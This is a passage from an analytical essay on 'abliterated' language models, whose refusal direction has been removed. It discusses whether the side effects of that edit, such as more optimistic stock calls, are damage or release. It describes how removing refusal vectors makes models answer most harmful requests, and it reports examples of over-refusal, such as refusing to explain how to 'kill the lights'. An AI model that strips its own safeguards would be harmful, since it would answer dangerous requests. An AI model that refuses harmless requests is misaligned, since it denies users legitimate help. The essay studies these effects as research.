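| Words of uncertainty per 100 words | −0.95 | −2.17 | exploratory |
| Share of one-week horizons | −0.24 points | −42.0 points | exploratory |

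Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting these data, and only the prediction of more up calls clearly succeeded. The 95% confidence intervals for the increase were 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. The effect appeared for both large and mid-sized companies, and in weeks when the market fell or rose.

Another prediction was that the edited models would give fewer confidence ratings of 0.45 or below. It failed because hardly any model gave such a rating. After seeing the data, Fafuła tried a cut-off of 0.60. The share of Gemma's ratings at or below it rose from 16% to 30%, the opposite of the prediction.

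The remaining prediction was that the confessions would express less doubt. Fafuła had promised to finalize the list of doubt words before the run but did so afterwards, and therefore reports the result as exploratory. The result also depends on which words are on the list. Words of uncertainty became rarer in both model families, while words like "although" and "despite" became more common. If both kinds count as doubt, doubt rose in Gemma and fell in Qwen.

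Fafuła reports these failures, which makes the successful prediction easier to trust. But the study is a draft by one person, who also runs the fund simulator that produced the briefs and has not released the briefs. It covers one task, in Polish, and one publisher of abliterated models, whose exact procedure is not fully public. The index of large companies rose by 15.4% over the period, which can't explain why two models that read the same briefs disagreed, but the gap might differ in another market or kind of task. Fafuła also notes that the optimism may be a general positivity that is not specific to shares.

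### Damage or release?

Fafuła calls the result "not liberation but collateral damage" for two reasons. The unedited models never refused the task, so refusal was not holding back an underlying opinion. If the edit had only removed inhibitions, it should have made both model families more confident, but their confidence moved in opposite directions.

The argument from the lack of refusals holds only if the refusal direction does nothing until a model refuses. Suppose a model refuses when its activation along that direction exceeds 5, and each unit of activation also lowers the score for an up call by 0.2. A brief that produces 2 units won't cause a refusal, but it will lower the score by 0.4. Removing the direction would then allow some up calls that it had been preventing, even though the model had never refused.

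Two papers make this possibility plausible. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) computed separate directions for declining a question because it is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would be harmful. In Qwen3 4B, steering along one of these directions also changed how often the model declined for the other reasons, while random vectors had no effect. The refusal direction may therefore represent a more general reluctance to commit to an answer. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) similarly found that adding the refusal vector made Llama 2 7B Chat more conservative on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions.

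Safety training can also make a model cautious about money. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B to be harmless, helpful and honest. Most of its answers about its attitude to risk were neutral before the training, and 98% were risk-averse afterwards. The average score it gave companies' future investment, based on their earnings calls, fell from 0.124 to 0.001. Removing refusal might undo some of this caution. But Ouyang and colleagues did not look for a direction inside the model, and training for helpfulness or honesty alone also lowered the score, so the caution need not lie along the refusal direction.

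Tone may be another link. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that words typical of refusals, such as "can't", lie in a negative and calm region of a model's emotional space, while words typical of compliance lie in a more positive one. Steering Llama 3.1 8B toward greater emotional intensity lowered its refusal rate from 86.5% to 59.5%. If the link also works in reverse, removing refusal could make a model's language more positive, and "up" may simply be the more positive word. The edit might then have changed the models' choice of words more than their view of the shares.

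The opposite shifts in confidence are also weak evidence against release, which needn't affect every model the same way because training may have held back different things in each. Gemma's change was also tiny, equivalent to a fall from 0.700 to 0.692, so it would be more accurate to say that Qwen became more confident and Gemma hardly changed on average. With only two families, even effects with random signs would be as likely to agree as to disagree, so the shared optimism is also little evidence for release.

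Fafuła also uses "damage" in two senses. In reply to the objection that abliteration just made the models worse, the paper describes the changes as "structure, not damage". This is compatible with the paper's use of "collateral damage" if that phrase means a side effect and "damage" alone means a loss of ability, but a side effect is not necessarily a malfunction. On the study's checks, Qwen followed instructions equally well before and after the edit. The best evidence of damage comes from Gemma. When it had to name an event that would change its mind, it gave a concrete price or level in 95% of its answers before the edit and 85% after.

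Two missing controls would help more than further argument. One is to remove a random direction instead of the refusal direction. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) used this control. The researchers wrote the beginning of a model's answer and then asked the model whether it had intended those words. Models said yes less often for these planted words than for their own. In Gemma 3 27B, this gap averaged 17.6 percentage points after removing a random direction, but only 2.4 after removing the refusal direction. In Qwen3 14B, however, removing a random direction narrowed the gap about as much as removing the refusal direction did. If random removals made Fafuła's models equally optimistic, the optimism would have nothing to do with refusal.

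The other missing control is a snapshot of the model from before refusal training. If that version was already as optimistic as the abliterated one, the better explanation would be that the edit released existing optimism. A tester could also strengthen the refusal direction, which should produce fewer up calls if that direction had been suppressing them. For now, "off-target effect" is the safest description of the optimism, because it leaves open whether the edit released or damaged something.

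### What the optimism is

Nobody trained the edited models to be optimistic about shares, and huihui-ai published them as models that don't refuse. On a selected-effects account, the optimism therefore has no function. Even if the models become popular because they never refuse, the optimism will spread only because it accompanies the trait people want.

The optimism could still be a symptom of a malfunction if training had selected the host's weights for treating good and bad news evenly and they no longer do. The stock calls can't establish this, because nobody knows how many up calls the briefs justified. The unedited models may have made too few.

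If we judge by what people use the model for, whether the disposition is a malfunction depends on the user. No model, edited or not, did better than buying the shares and holding them. But for large companies, the edited Gemma's calls gained an average of 0.57% in weeks when the market rose and lost 0.61% in weeks when it fell, while the original's stayed close to zero in both. A user who wanted advice that didn't depend on the market could reasonably call this a fault, though someone using the model to write crime fiction would probably never notice it.

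The optimism isn't a goal on structural accounts either. Predicting that a share will rise can't make it rise, and the models had no other way to influence the price, so a dispositionalist would find nothing that the models were trying to bring about. If the optimism is a mental state at all, it is more like a belief than a desire, since the edited models treat the same evidence as more favourable. The optimism is therefore not a goal on either a historical or a structural account, and nobody has yet shown that it is a malfunction.

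### A shifted bias and a redirected plan

An added constant can explain a shifted bias. Suppose a model predicts that a share will rise whenever its evidence score is above zero, and an edit adds 0.3 to every score. The model will now also predict a rise for shares that used to score between −0.3 and 0. We can predict this change, like the shop adviser's fixed push, without supposing that the model wants anything.

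The maze network that Mini and colleagues redirected made different moves when the walls were different, but its destination stayed roughly the same. A constant can't explain those moves, so redirecting a plan is better evidence of a goal.

Consistency alone is not enough. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

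Bias is the error that remains when they average over many attempts, and variance is the inconsistency between attempts. They interpret errors that are mostly bias as consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and errors that are mostly variance as incoherence. This helps rule out goals, because a model that does something different every time is probably not pursuing one. But consistent error doesn't show that a model has a goal. Bathroom scales that always show 72 kilograms for a person who weighs 70 have a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 0, and they have no goal. Fafuła's models were also consistent, giving the same call in all five samples more than 90% of the time.

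A tester could look for a goal behind the up calls by giving the models more to do, such as choosing which analysts to consult. If the edited model kept choosing cheerful analysts and dropping gloomy ones, and found another way to avoid bad news when the tester prevented this, a constant would no longer explain its behaviour.

Looking inside the model requires similar care. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 4B in a text maze where a wind carries the player to a reward or a punishment. Pushing the model's activations along a direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones changed 3.8% of its moves, while random directions changed at most 1%. Removing the direction changed 8.2% of moves, but forecasts of a good or bad wind still affected the moves almost as much as before. The effect of pushing along the direction is therefore not enough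 to show that the model uses it to respond to good or bad news.

An edit can therefore change many decisions without removing what its direction seems to represent. Likewise, removing the refusal direction through abliteration changed the stock calls, but this doesn't show that the direction had contained pessimism. In Li and colleagues' model, reinforcement learning in mazes strengthened the link. Removing such directions at three layers weakened the effect of the forecasts by 2% before this training and by 19% after it. On a representationalist account, a direction that guides choices in this way is a better candidate for part of a goal.

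### Repairing mistaken refusals

The operation that removes a model's refusals can also correct mistaken ones. Many chat models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama 2 7B Chat refused to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room, saying it shouldn't encourage violence. After Wang and colleagues edited the model, it told the user to find the switch.

To make this edit, Wang and colleagues computed a false-refusal vector. They used the same method as for a refusal direction, but replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful. Removing this vector stopped the false refusals, but it also stopped many correct ones, because the vector overlapped with the true-refusal direction. They therefore subtracted the overlap and removed only the remaining vector, which was at right angles to the true-refusal direction.

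| Vector removed from Llama 2 7B Chat | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests that sound harmful answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| True refusal | 93.0% | 100% |
| False refusal, with the overlap | 46.1% | 100% |
| False refusal, without the overlap | 3.1% | 65.6% |

Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed. The method worked less well in some larger models. Llama 2 13B, for instance, answered 5.5% of harmless requests that sound alarming before the edit and only 26.7% after it.

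This edit is a repair by the developer's standard. It is also a repair on a historical account, if training selected the model's weights for helping with harmless requests. But the operation is the same projection that produces an abliterated model, with a different vector. Someone who saw only the arithmetic couldn't tell whether the edit had damaged or repaired the model.

People who have seen the results may still disagree about what counts as a repair. Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting only part of the overlap, which makes the edited model more willing to answer. They asked it how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking. The model refused when they subtracted all of the overlap. With 80% subtracted, it helped but warned that this could harm the health of the fish, and with 60% it gave straightforward instructions. Most cooks would prefer the last answer, but the 60% setting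 also makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

Repairing one behavior can damage another. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, count refusing a harmful request as correct and refusing a legitimate task as an error. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the general refusal direction lowered the rate of mistaken refusals from 55% to 25%, but it lowered the rate of correct refusals more, from 65% to 20%. They found that the directions behind mistaken refusals vary with the task, for example between translation and sentiment analysis. A method that adjusted to the task eliminated mistaken refusals in their test, but correct refusals still fell to 30%.

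Their standard is debatable too. They count it as a mistake when a model won't translate a question about making chlorine gas at home, because translation is a legitimate task. But a developer who worries that people will use translation to get around the model's safeguards might want it to refuse. An edit that made the model translate the question would damage it by that developer's standard and repair it by a translation company's.

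### A new taste in music

Brain interventions can also unintentionally change what a person likes. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006, surgeons implanted electrodes to stimulate his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. Within six months, his disorder had gone from extremely severe to mild, and he began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

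For decades, Mr. B. had listened to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs, without caring much about music. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years he listened to almost nothing else. But whenever the stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

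This is stronger evidence of a changed preference than a rise in up calls. Besides rating one song more highly, Mr. B. looked for other songs, compared Cash's performances from different decades and bought recordings. A wish to hear Johnny Cash explains all of this. Mantione and colleagues considered whether the listening might be a new compulsion, but it gave him pleasure and he felt no anxiety if someone stopped him. They also suggested that the music may have suited his new self-confidence. If so, the treatment may have brought out a taste that his illness had suppressed.

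The case suggests that a preference can begin without a long history of learning. Mr. B. says the first song moved him at once, before he could have learned that Cash's music was rewarding. What he learned later was not enough to sustain the preference, which disappeared whenever the stimulation stopped. A historical account can allow for this, because it may require both a history and a suitable present state.

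However, his love of Johnny Cash did depend partly on learning. The electrodes carried no information about Cash. That came from the radio, just as an abliterated model's answers come from information already in the host. His first reaction to the songs had no history of feedback behind it, but his enjoyment then led him to play more of them, and on Shea's account this kind of feedback gives a habit a function.

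The case also involves only one patient, and nobody appears to have switched the stimulation on and off without his knowledge to see whether his taste still changed. Mr. B. felt pleasure, which matters on theories that connect desire with feeling, and it is unclear whether a language model feels anything. Like steering, the stimulation worked only while it was on, whereas a weight edit lasts until someone reverses it. Most importantly, his brain could keep learning after the operation, and his first reaction to "Ring of Fire" apparently grew into a lasting preference through experience. A new bias in a frozen model can't develop that way.
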